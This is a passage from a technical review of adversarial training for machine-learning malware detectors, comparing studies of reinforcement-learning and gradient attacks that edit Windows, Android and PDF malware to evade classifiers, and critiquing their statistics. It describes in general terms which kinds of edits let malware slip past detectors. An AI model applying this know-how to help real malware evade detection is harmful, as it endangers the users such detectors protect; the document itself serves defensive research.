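| Malware or harmless | 1,000 | 73.8% | 0.0% |
| Malware or harmless | 2,000 | 80.2% | 1.6% |
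| Malware family | 1,000 | 100% | 0.0% |
| Malware family | 2,000 | 99.8% | 0.5% |

In the paper's table, the final success rate is 0 only for the smaller budget, although it is given as "always 0" in the text. With 2,000 edits, agents still found a few evasions of both classifiers.

The classifier's scores changed just as much. Before hardening, the two-class model gave the correct class an average probability of 0.31 after an attack of up to 1,000 edits. After hardening, the average was 1.00 to two decimal places. The agents' edits now hardly affected the score, so their attacks failed by a wide margin. The result held across several runs with different training settings.

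This is a very large improvement against an attacker with the same list of edits. But the classifier may still rely on shortcuts that the agent could not change, since the harmless and malicious programs came from different sources and partly from different years.

### One round or many

Early attempts at hardening often retrained the classifier only once. In 2018, Anderson and colleagues added 1,543 evasive ransomware programs to a training set of 100,000. The agent's success rate on new ransomware fell from 12 to 8 percent, a difference of about eight programs in a test set of at most 200. They tested the retrained classifier against the old agent, so a new agent might have found more evasions.

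Retraining on more evasions of the same classifier doesn't necessarily help. In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (2016), 73 percent of altered malware got past the original network. Retraining on 100 altered samples reduced this to 67 percent, but retraining on more samples raised it again, to as much as 79 percent.

In *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026) compared retraining once with retraining over repeated rounds. They used MAB-Malware, the bandit search by Song and colleagues, to attack a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. In each round, they reran the attack on the original training malware and trained a classifier on the clean data plus all evasions so far. They stopped when the attack found no new evasions.

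They ran the experiment separately for three malware families and attacked each final classifier afresh:

| Family | Evasion rate, no retraining | After one retraining | After all rounds | New evasions in each round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 95.8% | 6.3% | 0% | 130, 139, 5, 4 |
| DCRat | 96.0% | 90.0% | 0% | 155, 155, 155 |
| Strab | 77.4% | 45.3% | 1.9% | 128, 118, 25, 99, 1 |

One retraining removed most of the evasions for Mokes. It barely helped for DCRat, where the attack found another 155 evasions in each of the next two rounds before it suddenly stopped working. (In the paper's text, DCRat's evasion rate rises to 90 percent after one retraining, but in the table it falls to 90 percent from 96.) Strab's count fell to 25 and then jumped to 99, so one round with few evasions doesn't mean that the attacker has run out of options.

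The experiment was small. Each family had 500 samples, half of them malicious, and the percentages are based on only 48 to 53 malicious test programs. DCRat's drop from 96 to 90 percent was three programs. Even a result of no evasions in 50 attempts is compatible with a true evasion rate of up to about 6 percent. Jurečková and colleagues also emphasise that a successful evasion of the final Strab classifier took 3,118 queries on average, up from 31, but only one of the 53 programs (1.9 percent) evaded that classifier, so the average is a single measurement.

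The Mokes figures are also hard to reconcile. Only 6 percent of test programs evaded the classifier after one retraining, yet the second round of attacks on the training malware produced 139 evasions, at least two thirds of the Mokes programs outside the test set. The classifier may have worked much better on the test programs, or the two experiments may have produced different classifiers.

Repeated rounds also provided more training data, which could explain part of the gain. The final DCRat classifier trained on 465 evasions, compared with 155 after one retraining. A fairer comparison would retrain once on 465 evasions of the original classifier. The 2016 result suggests that this would work less well than repeated rounds, because those evasions would mostly exploit the same weaknesses, but that study used a different attack and a neural network.

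The PDF experiment by Tong and colleagues supports retraining for many rounds. They retrained SL2013 on evasions made from 40 malicious files. EvadeML still found many new evasions in the first few rounds, and it began to fail regularly only after six. By the tenth round, it could no longer produce an evasion from any of the 40 files.

### Why later rounds need more search

Each round removes the evasions that were easiest to find. The next agent then succeeds less often, gets less feedback to learn from, and produces fewer examples for retraining. If the defender gives every agent the same amount of training, the later rounds may add almost nothing.

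McFadden and colleagues measured this while hardening Android detectors with the white-box version of REPLICANT. They compared a fixed amount of agent training with a schedule that doubled it every five rounds:

| Rounds | New evasions, fixed training | Agent training under the doubling schedule | New evasions, doubling schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 40,573 | 1× | 40,166 |
| 6–10 | 1,721 | 2× | 5,645 |
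| 11–15 | 370 | 4× | 6,644 |

With fixed training, the count fell from 15,776 in the first round to 1,930 in the fifth and 82 in the last, but the classifier could still have had many weaknesses that a longer search would find. Under the doubling schedule, the count jumped from 541 in round 10 to 3,444 in round 11, when the agent's training doubled for the second time. That classifier had already trained on more evasions than the one under the fixed schedule, but it still had many weaknesses that were too hard for the shorter search to find.

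Over all 15 rounds, the doubling schedule uses about 2.3 times as much agent training. McFadden and colleagues adopted it for their hardening experiments. The comparison counts evasions but doesn't measure how much robustness the extra ones add. It does show that stopping as soon as an agent finds nothing new can be premature, because a longer-trained agent might still succeed. A defender can check by training the last agent several times as long as usual before ending the loop.

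## Which attack to train against

Searching for evasions among real edits is slow, and each round of retraining makes it slower. A gradient attack can be thousands of times faster because it changes the classifier's input numbers directly, without checking whether any real program could produce them. If training on these inputs also protected against real evasions, defenders could skip most of the search.

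Defenders have few alternatives to adversarial training. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) tested twelve attacks and four defences, and found that, apart from adversarial training, most defences borrowed from image classification worked poorly on malware.

### The case against gradient steps

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues argue that training on impossible inputs wastes effort, and that gradient attacks tend to produce such inputs because the direction in which the loss rises fastest usually leads away from real programs. The attack can move the result to the nearest valid input, but that may undo the evasion.

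Their evidence is an antivirus classifier trained on gradient-based changes. Agents still evaded it with 72.2 percent of reports when allowed 1,000 edits and 71.8 percent when allowed 2,000, compared with 73.8 and 80.2 percent before this training. The version that identifies malware families didn't improve noticeably either. Agents evaded it with 99.5 and 99.8 percent of reports.

It is hard to tell how good this baseline was, because Tsingenopoulos and colleagues don't report how large the gradient-based changes were or how many steps the attack took. They also didn't test the retrained classifier against the gradient attack itself. If it resisted that attack but not the agent, the training worked but protected against the wrong changes. If it resisted neither, the training itself failed, perhaps because of poor settings.

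When features can only be 0 or 1, a gradient attack has to round its result, and careless rounding can make a successful evasion fail. *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems* (2025) introduces a rounding method designed to keep the attack's success rate high while changing few features.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect that impossible inputs can sometimes help. Let $R(x)$ be all the realistic alterations of a program $x$, and $B(x)$ everything that a cheap attack is allowed to produce. If $B(x)$ contains all of $R(x)$, then

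$$\max_{x'\in R(x)} L(\theta,x',y)\;\le\;\max_{x'\in B(x)} L(\theta,x',y)$$

If $B(x)$ contains every realistic alteration of $x$, a classifier that correctly classifies the worst input in $B(x)$ also correctly classifies all of those alterations. Training that uses little compute fails if realistic alterations lie outside $B(x)$, or if the attack doesn't find the worst inputs inside it. A defender can enlarge $B(x)$, but this risks more false alarms.

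An attack can use gradients and still produce realistic changes. *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware* (2018) trained a detector with the min-max formula of Mądry and colleagues, allowing only those changes to yes-or-no features that kept the malware working.

### When unrealistic examples help

In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) hardened two copies of a classifier for each of three tasks. They trained one copy against an unrealistic attack, which takes less compute, and the other against a realistic attack, using the same number of altered examples. They then tested both copies against realistic attacks.

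- **Text:** The realistic attack, TextFooler, replaces important words with synonyms, such as "poorly" with "faintly". The unrealistic attack, DeepWordBug, changes single characters, turning "poorly" into "pKorly". The researchers also tested the classifiers against PWWS, another synonym attack, which neither copy had trained on.
- **Botnet traffic:** A botnet is a network of hijacked computers. The realistic attack, FENCE, follows the gradient but keeps related traffic figures consistent, so that total bytes still equal the number of connections times the bytes per connection. The unrealistic attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which ignored these rules.
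- **Windows malware:** The realistic attack, AIMED, edits actual programs by a process of random variation and selection, and runs them in a sandbox to check that they still work. The main unrealistic attack was again PGD.

The table gives robust accuracy, so higher figures are better for the defender:

| Task | Tested against | No hardening | Unrealistic training | Realistic training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
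| Film reviews | TextFooler | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Film reviews | PWWS | 12.2% | 19.6% | 27.5% |
| Offensive tweets | TextFooler | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| Offensive tweets | PWWS | 18.5% | 28.0% | 45.0% |
| News topics | TextFooler | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| News topics | PWWS | 32.4% | 39.9% | 45.7% |
| Neris botnet | FENCE | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Rbot botnet | FENCE | 84.9% | 100% | 100% |
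| Virut botnet | FENCE | 70.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | AIMED | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

Training on unrealistic examples worked perfectly for botnets, helped somewhat for text and did almost nothing for malware. More of this training didn't help. Training on misspellings for 20 epochs instead of 5 still didn't match training on TextFooler's examples, and 6,000 unrealistic malware examples were no better than 1,500. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues cite this study in support of training on realistic examples, but the botnet results are evidence against needing them.

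The comparison somewhat favours realistic training, because the test usually used the same attack as that training. PWWS is a fairer test because it is independent of the training. Training on misspellings achieved 12 to 31 percent of the improvement from TextFooler training when both were tested against TextFooler, and 36 to 56 percent when both were tested against PWWS. The malware experiment has no such independent test.

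### What made the difference

To explain the results, Dyrmishi and colleagues measured how similar the two kinds of altered example were. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two changes and is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A measure they call aggressiveness compares the size of a change with the distance to the other class:

$$\text{aggressiveness}=\frac{D(x,\hat{x})}{D(x,x^{nn})}$$

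Here $D$ is the distance between two inputs, $\hat{x}$ is the altered version of $x$, and $x^{nn}$ is the nearest unaltered example that the classifier correctly assigns to the attacker's target class.

| Task | Cosine similarity | Aggressiveness, unrealistic | Aggressiveness, realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text (two data sets) | 0.89–0.92 | 0.78–0.90 | 0.80–0.84 |
| Botnets | 0.88–0.97 | 0.06–0.13 | 0.09–0.54 |
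| Malware (PGD) | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 |

They conclude that unrealistic examples are useful if they change the same features as realistic ones, in the same direction and by a similar amount relative to the distance to the other class. The unrealistic malware examples met none of these conditions. By that measure, the changes made by AIMED, the realistic attack, were about 2,000 times as large as those made by PGD, the unrealistic one, and they affected different features.

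But direction and size can't explain why hardening worked better for botnets than for text. The cosine values are similar in both, and the sizes of the changes match more closely in text, whereas FENCE's changes to two of the botnets were about four times as large as PGD's. Which features the attacks change matters more here. Both botnet attacks made their largest change to the same feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443, so training against PGD made the classifier rely less on the feature that FENCE exploited. In the text experiment, TextFooler's examples covered a wider area of the classifier's internal representation, including parts that the misspellings never reached.

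The inequality above helps explain why the botnet and malware results differ. In the botnet training, PGD and FENCE had the same limit on the total size of a change, so PGD could in principle make any change that FENCE could. In the malware experiment, PGD's limit was far below the size of AIMED's changes. Raising the limit didn't make PGD's changes larger, and Dyrmishi and colleagues left it low. The malware experiment therefore shows that training on small unrealistic changes failed to protect the classifier, but it doesn't show that unrealistic training fails in general.

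The malware classifier was also a random forest, which has no gradient for PGD to follow. The researchers made the PGD examples by attacking a neural network trained on the same data, and some of them may not have fooled the forest. This can't be the whole explanation, because retraining on another unrealistic attack, MoEvA2, also failed. MoEvA2 searches without gradients, and all its examples obeyed the rules the researchers had written for the features, such as keeping the number of imported functions consistent. After retraining on these examples, robust accuracy was 75.8 percent, slightly lower than with no hardening.

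MoEvA2 mostly changed how often each byte value occurred, probably because those features were the easiest to change without breaking a rule. AIMED also changed hundreds of features describing imported functions. Examples that look valid can therefore miss the features that real attacks change. MoEvA2 was also slow, taking 36 seconds per example, compared with 45 for AIMED and 0.002 for PGD.

### Cheaper versions of real attacks

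A defender can also save time by running a realistic attack with less effort. Lucas, Pai and colleagues tried this in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers* on MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes. They used three attacks from earlier research: IPR swaps instructions for equivalent ones, Disp moves blocks of code and fills the gaps with instructions that do nothing, and Kreuk adds bytes at the end of the file. All three use the gradient to choose among changes that keep the program working.

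With the original software, generating enough IPR examples for one epoch of training would have taken about 31 years on a single machine. Lucas and colleagues improved the code, spread the work over more than 140 parallel processes, and stopped each IPR or Disp attack after at most ten passes through the program instead of 200. One epoch then took one to ten days.

They tested the retrained detectors on 100 malicious programs, with the IPR and Disp attacks at their full 200 passes:

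| Training | Disp success | IPR success | Kreuk success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 26% | 84% |
| Random changes of the same type as the test | 78% | 26% | 79% |
| Guided changes of the same type as the test | 13% | 7% | 30% |
| All three guided attacks together | 14% | 13% | 21% |

Training on weak attacks gave good protection against strong ones. A single pass of Disp during training reduced the success rate of the 200-pass attack to 30 percent, and ten passes reduced it to 9 percent. One pass gave most of the benefit and took 28 seconds per program, compared with 101 seconds for ten. Training on Kreuk attacks that added at most 1 percent to the file also helped against attacks that added 5 percent.

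Random changes, by contrast, were just as realistic as the guided ones but rarely exploited the detector's weaknesses, so the detector learned little from them. They also saved little or no time. Guidance added at most 20 percent to the time needed for Disp and Kreuk, and the guided version of IPR was nearly four times as fast as the random one.

Lucas and colleagues also tried greedy training, which overwrites the bytes that most influence the verdict, up to 1 percent of the file, with the most misleading values. The resulting files aren't working programs. Greedy training reduced the success rates of the Disp, IPR and Kreuk attacks by 26, 16 and 36 percent, although it used none of them. It is unclear whether these figures are percentage points or shares of the original rates. Either way, training on each real attack worked better against that attack than greedy training did.

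Greedy training also reduced the detection rate for unaltered malware from 96 to 86 percent, with the alarm threshold set so that 0.1 percent of harmless programs triggered it. Overwriting 3 or 5 percent of each file lowered accuracy much further and made the real attacks more successful than before. In a later paper from the same group, *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months*, Lucas, Lin and colleagues describe Greedy training as faster but far less effective.

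These results differ from those of the malware experiment by Dyrmishi and colleagues, in which unrealistic examples gave no protection. One likely reason is that Greedy training attacked the detector itself and changed the bytes it relied on most. Kreuk and Disp exploit the same weakness by inserting bytes with an outsized effect on the verdict.

### Two attackers with the same edits

Even if every altered example is realistic, the choice of search still matters. McFadden and colleagues hardened seven Android detectors with REPLICANT, their learned agent, and hardened a second copy of each with APG, the greedy attack by Pierazzi and colleagues. Both attackers could use the same code fragments and had full access to the detector. After 15 rounds, the researchers tested every detector against both attackers:

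| Detector | REPLICANT's success after REPLICANT training | REPLICANT's success after APG training | APG's success after REPLICANT training | APG's success after APG training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 9.8% | 99.9% | 10.1% | 100.0% |
| SecSVM | 8.9% | 48.4% | 9.3% | 49.3% |
| Random forest | 1.9% | 77.4% | 3.7% | 7.8% |
| DeepDrebin | 7.2% | 12.1% | 17.2% | 13.6% |
| RAMDA | 16.0% | 86.9% | 14.0% | 19.6% |
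| HCC | 18.2% | 25.7% | 51.2% | 46.6% |
| DRMD | 7.6% | 86.4% | 8.8% | 12.2% |
| Mean | 9.9% | 62.4% | 16.3% | 35.6% |

On average, training on REPLICANT protected detectors against both attackers, while training on APG left them vulnerable to REPLICANT. The clearest example is the random forest, which after APG training caught over 90 percent of the malware that APG altered but missed 77 percent of the malware that REPLICANT altered.

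McFadden and colleagues attribute the difference to how varied the training examples are. APG always makes the same choices for a given app and detector, so its evasions in each round concentrate on a small part of the list of fragments. The detector learns to resist those fragments but may stay vulnerable to others. REPLICANT's evasions are more varied because they come from throughout the agent's training.

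This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of diversity. McFadden and colleagues don't say whether the two kinds of training used equal numbers of evasions, so REPLICANT's advantage could come partly from having more examples. They also didn't harden a detector using evasions built from randomly chosen fragments, though they used random choice as a baseline when comparing attacks. Random choice would produce very diverse evasions without any learning, so if it hardened detectors as well as REPLICANT did, a defender wouldn't need a learning agent. Lucas and colleagues got weak results from random changes, which suggests that diversity alone isn't enough, at least for detectors that read raw bytes.

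The averages also hide large differences between detectors. APG training failed completely on the linear SVM, which remained vulnerable even to APG itself, so poor generalisation to other attackers doesn't fully explain the failure. Without that detector, APG's mean success would be 24.9 percent after APG training and 17.4 percent after REPLICANT training, a much smaller gap.

For HCC and DeepDrebin, APG training gave slightly better protection against APG, although the differences are within the margin of error. HCC is the more worrying case, because APG still succeeded about half the time whichever attack HCC was trained against. After REPLICANT training, the agent got only 18 percent of malware past HCC, while APG's greedy search got 51 percent past it. The agent had access to all the same fragments but missed many evasions that the simpler search found.

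### Coverage, realism and cost

These studies differ in the detector, its features, the size of the changes and the method of retraining, so a result for one detector, such as the success of PGD against botnets, is a poor guide to another. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers* (Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2024) criticises earlier work for examining factors such as realism in isolation or relying on weak evaluations. Its framework, Rubik, tests adversarial training across different data, features, classifiers and training settings.

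*Fighting Fire with Fire* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) presents another defence for Android detectors, based on continuous attack. McFadden and colleagues describe it as a cycle of attack and retraining. But Zhang and colleagues compare the defence with KD_BU and LID, two methods for recognising altered inputs, so their results may have more to do with spotting evasions than with choosing training examples.

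A defender considering a fast attack mainly needs to check that it covers the features a real attacker can change. Dyrmishi and colleagues' conditions help with this, but applying them requires some realistic examples for comparison. A small trial is a more direct check. The defender can harden one copy of the classifier with 1,500 AIMED examples and another with 1,500 PGD examples, then attack both with a realistic method that was not used to train either. At the speeds Dyrmishi and colleagues measured, making the AIMED examples takes about 19 hours and making the PGD examples takes 3 seconds. If the PGD examples don't help, adding more is unlikely to help either, although Dyrmishi and colleagues only tested up to four times as many.

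The time it takes to make realistic training examples depends on the detector. AutoRobust and REPLICANT already train without rebuilding or running a program for each edit, so unrealistic examples save much less time there, and the defender can spend that time on a wider search instead. When each example requires disassembling a program and rewriting its code, as with IPR and Disp, a few passes of the real attack are a better compromise than either the full attack or random changes.

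Training on several attacks can cover evasions that a single attack misses. In the experiment by Lucas and colleagues, the detector trained on all three attacks resisted Disp and IPR slightly less well than detectors trained on those attacks alone, but it resisted Kreuk better. It also had 49 percent robust accuracy against a set of other edits, such as renaming and adding sections, compared with 23 percent for the original detector. A defender of HCC could add APG's evasions to REPLICANT's in every round, since the agent evidently misses some evasions.

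## What a low attack success rate shows

After the last round of retraining, the defender trains one more agent to attack the classifier. If the agent fails, either the permitted edits can't fool the classifier or the agent didn't find the ones that can. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues give a theorem that links the agent's results to the classifier's robustness. The theorem is correct, but it applies to a perfect attacker, and a trained agent may be much weaker.

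### The p-robustness theorem

Suppose an attacker earns a reward of 1 for evading the classifier within a time limit and 0 otherwise. According to the theorem, a classifier is robust with probability $p$ against a given capability set exactly when the attacker's optimal policy has an expected reward of $1-p$.

The proof takes one line. Each episode's reward $R$ is either 0 or 1, so

$$\mathbb{E}[R]=0\cdot P(\text{detected})+1\cdot P(\text{evaded})=P(\text{evaded})$$

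If the optimal policy's expected reward is $1-p$, the policy evades with probability $1-p$ and fails with probability $p$, which is what "robust with probability $p$" means here. The converse follows from the same equation.

Nearly all of this follows from the definitions. The average of a quantity that can only be 0 or 1 is the share of ones. The only substantial claim is that reinforcement learning can find the optimal policy. The proof supports this with the policy gradient theorem, a standard result that shows how to adjust a policy to raise its expected reward. But repeated small improvements can end at a policy that no small adjustment improves, even though a very different policy would do much better.

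A trained agent therefore gives only a lower bound on the best attacker's success rate:

$$q_{\text{agent}}\;\le\;q_{\text{best}}=1-p$$

If an agent evades detection with 30 percent of malware, $p$ is at most 0.7, apart from sampling error. If it never succeeds, the only bound is 1, which holds for any probability. The bound can also be loose. Against the hardened Android detector HCC, the learned agent succeeded 18 percent of the time, which would allow $p$ to be as high as 0.82, but the greedy search succeeded 51 percent of the time, so $p$ was at most 0.49.

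### Where AutoRobust departs from the theorem

AutoRobust rewards its agents for lowering the malware score. This differs from the theorem's reward and can favour a different policy. Suppose one policy lowers every report's score from 0.99 to 0.55, and another lowers half the scores from 0.99 to 0.45 and leaves the rest unchanged. With a detection threshold of 0.5, the first policy never evades and the second evades half the time. But the first earns 0.44 points per report and the second earns 0.27, so an agent that maximised its reward perfectly would choose the first.

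The proof also assumes that each action is one specific edit with one possible result, but many actions in AutoRobust insert random text. Suppose that only one word in a vocabulary of 100,000 would fool the classifier as a file name. An agent that draws 1,000 random words from that vocabulary has about a 1 percent chance of finding it, while a malware author who knows the word can type it. Under the theorem, the classifier's $p$ would then be about 0.99 against the agent's actions, but 0 against the capability set those actions are meant to represent.

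Another problem is that the proof matches states one to one with reports, but the 32 numbers the agent receives as its state leave out information such as which entries it has already edited. The best policy based on those numbers may be worse than the best policy based on the whole report.

McFadden and colleagues rebuilt the AutoRobust environment with public data for their review of mistakes in security research. They compared agents that could see the classifier's internal state, agents that couldn't, and a baseline that chose edits at random, using 20 runs with 20 test episodes each. Seeing the internal state did not reliably help. The trained agents could do better than random choice, but random choice was already strong, so much of the attack's success came from the list of available edits. If training adds little to an agent's skill, the agent's failure against a hardened classifier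 is weak evidence that no evasion exists.

Finally, $p$ depends on which programs the attacker starts from. AutoRobust's result applies to malware that came from three families and that the classifier detected before any edits. The theorem gives no reason to expect the same $p$ for a fourth family.

### How many failures are enough?

Even for the agent that the defender tested, a success rate of zero in a test doesn't mean a true rate of zero. If the agent's true success rate is $q$, then $n$ independent attempts all fail with probability $(1-q)^n$. The highest rate still compatible with this result at 95 percent confidence is the one that makes this probability 5 percent:

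$$(1-q)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad q=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Attempts, all failed | Highest compatible success rate |
|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues don't report how many malicious programs their final agents attacked. For the classifier that separates malware from harmless programs, they list training runs of 50,000 to 300,000 edits. A failed attack uses every edit allowed, so with a limit of 1,000 edits per report, an agent that never succeeds gets through 50 to 300 reports. With that many attacks, the result of 0.0 percent would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 6 percent for 50 reports, or 1 percent for 300.

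The final run was longer than the others, so the real limit may be lower. One of the other results, the 0.5 percent success rate against the malware-family classifier, must come from at least 182 reports, unless it is an average over several runs. With 182 failures and no successes, the limit would be about 1.6 percent.

The formula also requires independent attempts. Programs from the same malware family resemble each other, so if a trick fails on one Virlock sample, it will probably fail on the next. The defender learns less from a hundred such failures than from a hundred failures on unrelated programs.

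AutoRobust's success rate can also understate how well the agent attacks by the end of training, because it counts every episode in a round, including the early ones, when the agent has learned almost nothing. Suppose an agent evades detection with 5 of 300 reports, all of them among the last 50. Its overall success rate is 1.7 percent, but its rate over those last 50 is 10 percent. A defender can avoid this problem by freezing the agent after training and measuring its success rate only on additional malware.

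More attempts make the estimate of this agent's success rate more precise, but they don't narrow the gap between this agent and the best one. To narrow that gap, the defender has to try other agents, longer training and other kinds of search.

### Why the last agent has to be new

Testing the retrained classifier on altered reports the defender already has would take much less computing. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also ran this test, using reports they had held back from retraining. The classifier detected nearly 100 percent of them in all 15 rounds, while the success rate of newly trained agents fell only gradually. In the early rounds, then, a new agent could still get past a classifier that recognised almost everything the previous agent had made. The held-back reports came from the same agent as the training examples, so they couldn't reveal weaknesses that only another agent would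 exploit.

The term "robust accuracy" can obscure this difference. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues define it as accuracy on the held-back altered reports, but in their table of final results it is always 100 minus the attack success rate. For example, they give the original classifier an attack success rate of 73.8 percent and a robust accuracy of 26.2 percent. These figures come from attacks by a new agent and are much more informative than the near-perfect accuracy during training.

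The new agent also needs malware that the classifier hasn't seen. During hardening, the classifier trains on many altered versions of the same programs, and it may learn to recognise each program by the entries that the agents didn't change. If so, an agent that attacked those programs again would fail because the classifier recognised them, which wouldn't help the classifier detect new malware.

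### When the attacker gains new edits

A new agent still uses the old list of edits, but malware authors keep finding new edits. This growth beyond the list used in training is called capability drift. McFadden and colleagues measured its effect on the seven Android detectors they had hardened with REPLICANT and the greedy attack APG.

They set aside half of the 3,143 code fragments for Drebin and hardened each detector for 15 rounds with the other half. Then they attacked each detector six times, with full access to it. The first attacker had only the fragments used in training, and each later one got another 10 percent of the full list, about 314 fragments, until the last had all of them. They repeated the experiment with ten random seeds and two training periods.

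| Detectors hardened with | REPLICANT's success with the training half | REPLICANT's success with the full list |
|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 8.7% | 91.3% |
| APG | 49.5% | 96.1% |

REPLICANT's success rate rose as its list grew. Detectors hardened with REPLICANT resisted its attacks better at every step than those hardened with APG, but the gap shrank from 40.8 percentage points to 4.9. APG's attacks initially succeeded 14.6 percent of the time against detectors hardened with REPLICANT and 26.6 percent of the time against those hardened with APG, but this difference largely disappeared as the list grew.

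These detectors could be hardened. When McFadden and colleagues used the full list of fragments in training, REPLICANT's attacks using the same list succeeded only 9.9 percent of the time. The rise to 91.3 percent therefore comes from the fragments missing from training.

This is strong evidence that hardening removed the detectors' dependence on particular known changes but not on brittle features in general. Retraining did not teach the detectors to discount signs of harmlessness that no agent had added to malware. The 8.7 percent success rate looked like general robustness only because the attacker and the defender had the same list of changes.

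Hardening might even make the remaining weaknesses worse. For example, a detector might add up points and raise the alarm when the total is above zero. A malicious app has 1.5 points, and two features common in harmless apps, A and B, each subtract 1, so an attacker has to add both to evade detection. If the defender hardens the detector against an attacker who can add only A, training could reduce A's effect to zero and make B subtract 2. Harmless apps that have both features would get the same score as before, so test results on unaltered apps might not change. But an attacker who discovers how to add B could now evade detection with B alone. One could check whether this happens in practice by using only the held-out fragments to attack the detectors before and after hardening.

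The experiment may overstate the danger because it doubled the attacker's list of edits, while a real attacker might discover only a few new edits at a time. It may also understate the danger because the held-out fragments were the same kind of edit as the ones in training. Both halves added code from harmless apps, and fragments from different halves could add some of the same features. A new kind of edit, such as DroidBreaker's encryption of web addresses, can remove features that no fragment could change.

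McFadden and colleagues conclude that defenders have to keep updating the list and retraining, just as they update detectors when ordinary software changes. A defender can also run the same test before releasing a classifier, by hiding one category of edits during hardening (for AutoRobust, this might be registry keys) and then giving it to the attacker. If the success rate jumps, the classifier will probably be vulnerable to edits the defender hasn't thought of. The defender can then harden the released version with the complete list.

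### When both sides keep learning

An attacker can also improve without any new edits. In *The Adaptive Arms Race*, Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023) used reinforcement learning for both the attacker and the defender of an image classifier. The attacker sees only the label the classifier gives each picture it submits. It starts with a picture that already has the label it wants, then moves that picture step by step closer to the one it wants to disguise, while keeping the label. In the experiments on small colour photographs, the two pictures started an average of 20 units apart, and the attack succeeded if it reduced the distance to 3 within 5,000 queries.

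The defender looks for queries that resemble earlier suspicious ones. It answers these with the second most likely label instead of the true prediction, which misdirects the attack. A learning defender uses an agent to adjust how similar a query must be to count as suspicious. A learning attacker uses an agent to tune settings such as step sizes and, in the later contests, to disguise its queries.

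The researchers tested two published attacks. BAGS searches at random. HopSkipJump spends most of its queries estimating the classifier's gradient at the boundary between two labels, then moves the picture along it. Each figure below comes from 100 attacks on a classifier without adversarial training:

| Attacker | Defender | BAGS success | HopSkipJump success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | None | 5% | 100% |
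| Learning | None | 100% | 100% |
| Standard settings | Fixed rule | 0% | 7% |
| Learning | Fixed rule | 93% | 85% |
| Standard settings | Learning | 0% | 0% |
| Learning | Trained, then frozen | 30% | 2% |
| Trained, then frozen | Learning | 0% | 0% |
| Learning | Learning, best result for the attacker | 5% | 23% |
| Learning | Learning, best result for the defender | 0% | 1% |

BAGS had low success rates with its standard settings because the attack was badly tuned. Against an undefended classifier, it succeeded 5 percent of the time with those settings and every time with learned ones. Adversarial training of the classifier hardly changed these rates, which were then 4 and 100 percent.

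The swings in the table happen because once one side stops changing, the other faces a fixed environment and can learn the best response to it. In AutoRobust's rounds, each new agent also learns against a frozen classifier. After the last round, the classifier goes into use and stays frozen, so real attackers can learn against it.

When both sides learn at the same time, they may never reach an equilibrium. The researchers interpret the levelling off of success rates as a sign that they did. But the last two rows have the same set-up and differ only in which result the researchers selected. On handwritten digits, HopSkipJump had a 36 percent success rate when they selected for the attacker and 0 percent when they selected for the defender. A single low success rate therefore shows little without the results of the other runs.

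This defence also works only against attackers who send many related queries. It wouldn't stop someone who builds an evasion on a surrogate classifier and submits it once, so the researchers recommend it as a complement to adversarial training.

### Robustness by proof

A proof can cover every attacker limited to a given list of edits, including attackers that nobody has trained. The proof by Gimenez and colleagues requires that no permitted edit lowers a feature and that the classifier is monotonic, meaning that its score never falls when a feature rises. Under these conditions, every program that triggers the alarm still triggers it after any number of permitted edits. The proof does not require an optimal agent or a sample of attacks.

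To meet the condition on features, Gimenez and colleagues chose 40 by hand. These features include the number of sections in a Windows program, the number of functions it imports, and signs of tampering such as a missing signature.

They tested several detectors with eight published attacks, each limited to 60 seconds, on 200 malicious programs that the detector had recognised. The AUC in the table is the probability that a detector scores a random malicious program higher than a random harmless one, and guessing would give 50 percent.

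| Detector | Features | AUC | Programs that no attack got through | Proof applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees | EMBER's | 97.5% | 75.0% | No |
| Monotonic boosted trees | EMBER's | 92.7% | 73.5% | No |
| Boosted decision trees | 40 chosen by hand | 92.3% | 99.0% | No |
| Neural network | 40 chosen by hand | 89.9% | 100% | No |
| Monotonic boosted trees | 40 chosen by hand | 76.2% | 100% | Yes |
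| Monotonic neural network | 40 chosen by hand | 69.0% | 100% | Yes |

Of the three results of 100 percent, the ones for the monotonic detectors are stronger than the one for the ordinary neural network, because the proof rules out every attack that meets its assumptions. After 200 failures against the ordinary network, the true success rate of these eight attacks could still be as high as 1.5 percent, and some other attack might do much better. The second row shows that a monotonic classifier isn't enough by itself, because attackers can lower many of EMBER's features.

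The proof relies on monotonicity, and making the boosted trees monotonic lowered the AUC by 16 percentage points with the same 40 features. In a monotonic detector, a higher feature value can never lower the maliciousness score. If a large office program has higher values than a small piece of malware on all 40 features, the office program must get at least as high a score.

Gimenez and colleagues also prove that any robust detector can be rewritten as a monotonic one with suitable features, so in principle the loss of accuracy isn't inevitable. But they construct those features from the robust detector's scores, so the proof doesn't help anyone who doesn't already have such a detector.

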